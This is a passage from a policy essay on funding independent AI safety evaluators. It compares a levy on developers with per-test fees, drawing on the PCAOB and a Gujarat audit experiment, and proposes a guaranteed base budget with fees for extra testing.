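Garcia and Siegel Singh cite financial auditing as one of their models. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the firms that audit public companies. It gets its money mainly from a compulsory levy on public companies and securities brokers and dealers.

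The levy will raise $306 million for 2026, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Each public company's share depends on its stock market value. A company pays the same amount whether or not the board inspects its auditor that year, and regardless of how harsh the inspection is.

The board's workload doesn't depend on customer orders either. It must inspect firms annually if they have at least 100 public-company clients and at least once every three years if they have fewer, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains. It must also publish a report on each inspection.

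However, the levy pays only for checking the auditors. Public companies still pay for the audits themselves.

| | Gujarat experiment | Proposed AI clearinghouse | US public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the audit | Pool raised for the study | Developers that opt in, through a pool | The audited company |
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The clearinghouse | The audited company |
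| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges | The government | PCAOB, funded by the levy |

The PCAOB shows that a levy can fund a large inspection body for many years, but it isn't evidence that pooled payment makes auditors more honest.

The PCAOB's recent history also shows that a levy doesn't keep politics out of funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must approve both the board's budget and its levy each year. According to an SEC order, the levy can't exceed the expenses the board is entitled to recover. After pressure from the SEC, the PCAOB (2025) adopted a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before. The levy fell by a larger share, almost a fifth, from $375.9 million.

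The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called his agency's oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority and said the levy works as a tax on public companies, according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). A more serious concern is that someone could use control of the board to weaken its inspections. The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog raises the suspicion that the board's staff are under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms, though better audits could also explain good inspection results.

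The levy may still have limited the damage. Thomson Reuters reports that the SEC's own staff had shrunk by 15% since early 2025, compared with the board's 9.4% budget cut. One year of cuts is too little evidence to conclude that levies are generally safer.

### The case for funding basic capacity separately

Basic testing capacity includes the permanent staff, secure facilities and tests that an evaluator needs before any particular model arrives. An evaluator can try to recover the cost of this capacity by charging for each test it runs, or it can fund the capacity separately.

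Charging for each test makes it hard to keep staff between releases. The evaluator in the worked example gets about 21 models a year, or roughly five a quarter, but they arrive at random. In about one quarter in nine, it would receive two or fewer. If fees were its only income, it would lose more than half of its normal income for that quarter while still owing full salaries. It could save money by laying off a virologist, but AI companies and other evaluators would readily hire that person, and the next biological test might arrive a week later.

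When staff have no model to test, they can also develop better tests. Apollo Research, for instance, needed new experiments to judge Claude Opus 4.6, and somebody has to pay for such experiments before the developer submits its model. A developer buying one test has little reason to fund this work for its own next model, let alone for its rivals' models.

Separate funding also makes evaluators more independent, because they can write a critical report or refuse a four-day testing window without risking their payroll. They would still need the developer's permission to see the model, so a pool would help most alongside a legal right of access.

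Public research centres could offer the same financial independence without a pool. In her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu notes that the centres' agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, another of the federation's papers, argues that such a centre could compete with industry for staff better than a traditional government office can.

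A levy based on size would be fairer to small developers than a flat fee. Suppose two testing teams cost $40 million a year. A flat fee split equally among 21 models would be about $1.9 million per model, or nearly 4% of revenue for a newcomer that earns $50 million a year and releases one model. If each developer instead paid in proportion to its revenue, and the industry earned $100 billion in total, the newcomer would owe $20,000 and a company with $40 billion in revenue would owe $16 million.

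The levy could be based on a company's revenue or its AI spending, whichever is higher, so that a company with a costly model and no sales yet would still pay. Large developers might object to paying for their competitors' tests, but they also have the most to lose if another company's badly tested model causes a disaster and the public turns against AI.

Where testing is voluntary, a levy would also remove the small reason that a separate fee gives developers to skip a test, because they would already have paid.

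### The case against it

A tester with guaranteed funding usually depends on whoever guarantees it. Congress can cut an appropriation, and officials can reduce a levy, as the SEC did. An evaluator might survive losing one of many paying customers more easily than an institute would survive losing its only source of money. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, which has only about five large customers. Fees also didn't stop the administration from cutting staff at the FDA.

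Guaranteed funding also makes managers less careful with money. If income doesn't depend on finishing tests, they can hire people they don't need or spend months perfecting one experiment while models wait to be tested. Someone outside the organisation has to ask whether the work is worth the money. Atkins's demand that the PCAOB levy be spent carefully is reasonable for this reason, whether or not one agrees with his cuts.

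Market competition is a poor substitute for a common pool when customers prefer a lenient report. In Gujarat, competition led auditors to sell audits for less than it cost to take the measurements they were supposed to contain. The pool paid almost twice the usual price, and at least some of the extra money went to real work. A low price for an AI evaluation could mean that the evaluator is efficient or that it hardly tested the model.

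It would also be difficult to set the right price for tests paid for from a pool. Duflo and colleagues calculated their flat rate from the regulator's own charges for taking and analysing samples, but AI evaluators have no such price list because many of their tests are new. The pool could pay for actual staff hours and computing up to a limit, and publish the cost of each evaluation so that outsiders could spot unusual bills.

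The most practical objection is that a fixed budget can't grow quickly when demand jumps. The PCAOB sets its budget once a year and needs the SEC to approve it. That suits inspections with a timetable set by law, but AI developers can release many more models than anyone expected when the budget was set. If submissions doubled in the worked example, two shared teams would be busy 80% of the time, and the average wait would rise from under three days to about three and a half weeks. With a fee for each test, the tester's income would rise when it needed more people.

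The case for separate funding is stronger overall, because outsiders can measure and address waste and waiting times but may never learn that an evaluator softened a report to keep a customer. However, a fixed budget grows slowly, and fees could help with that problem.

### A guaranteed base with fees for added work

A levy or appropriation could pay for the base, and developers could pay fees only for extra work. The division might look like this:

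| Funding | Work covered |
|---|---|
| Levy or appropriation | Permanent staff, secure facilities and new tests |
| Levy or appropriation | A full assessment of each developer's first few models a year |
| Levy or appropriation | Repeat checks, extra tests the evaluator considers necessary and one retest after a fix |
| Fee | Models beyond the yearly allowance |
| Fee | Later retests and tests that the developer requests for its own purposes |

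Who should pay for extra work depends partly on who asks for it. If an evaluator found something alarming and had to bill the developer to investigate it, the developer could refuse to pay, so the base should cover that investigation. The base should also cover the first retest, because charging for it would discourage developers from fixing problems and having the fixes checked.

The government has good reason to pay part of the base funding, since much of the benefit of safety testing goes to people who never buy an AI model. A 2024 report by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended federal support for the people and tools needed for independent AI evaluation. The case for a levy on developers is that they create the risk and profit from the models. Combining public money with a levy would make the base funding less dependent on one decision in Congress, provided the law set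 a minimum public share, as it does for drug review.

Fees could then fund more testing if submissions surged. If submissions doubled from 21 to 42 a year, a third team at $20 million would bring the average wait back under three days, as long as all three teams shared one queue. If all 21 extra models were above their developers' allowances, a fee of just under $1 million each would pay for the team. A new developer's first model would fall within its allowance, so the developer would pay only the levy.

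Like the FDA's voucher fees, this money would arrive too late to prevent the first delays, so the pool would need a reserve. A reserve of ten million dollars would pay for a third team for six months and let the tester start hiring as soon as developers announced their plans. If the surge ended, the tester could move the new staff into permanent posts as others left.

Developers should pay the fees into the pool at cost, and the evaluator's pay should be the same whether a test counts as basic or extra. Otherwise, evaluators could earn more by leaving tests out of the basic assessment and selling them as extras. The same rules for assigning evaluators and publishing results should also apply to both, so that a developer can't buy a second, more flattering report from an evaluator of its choice.
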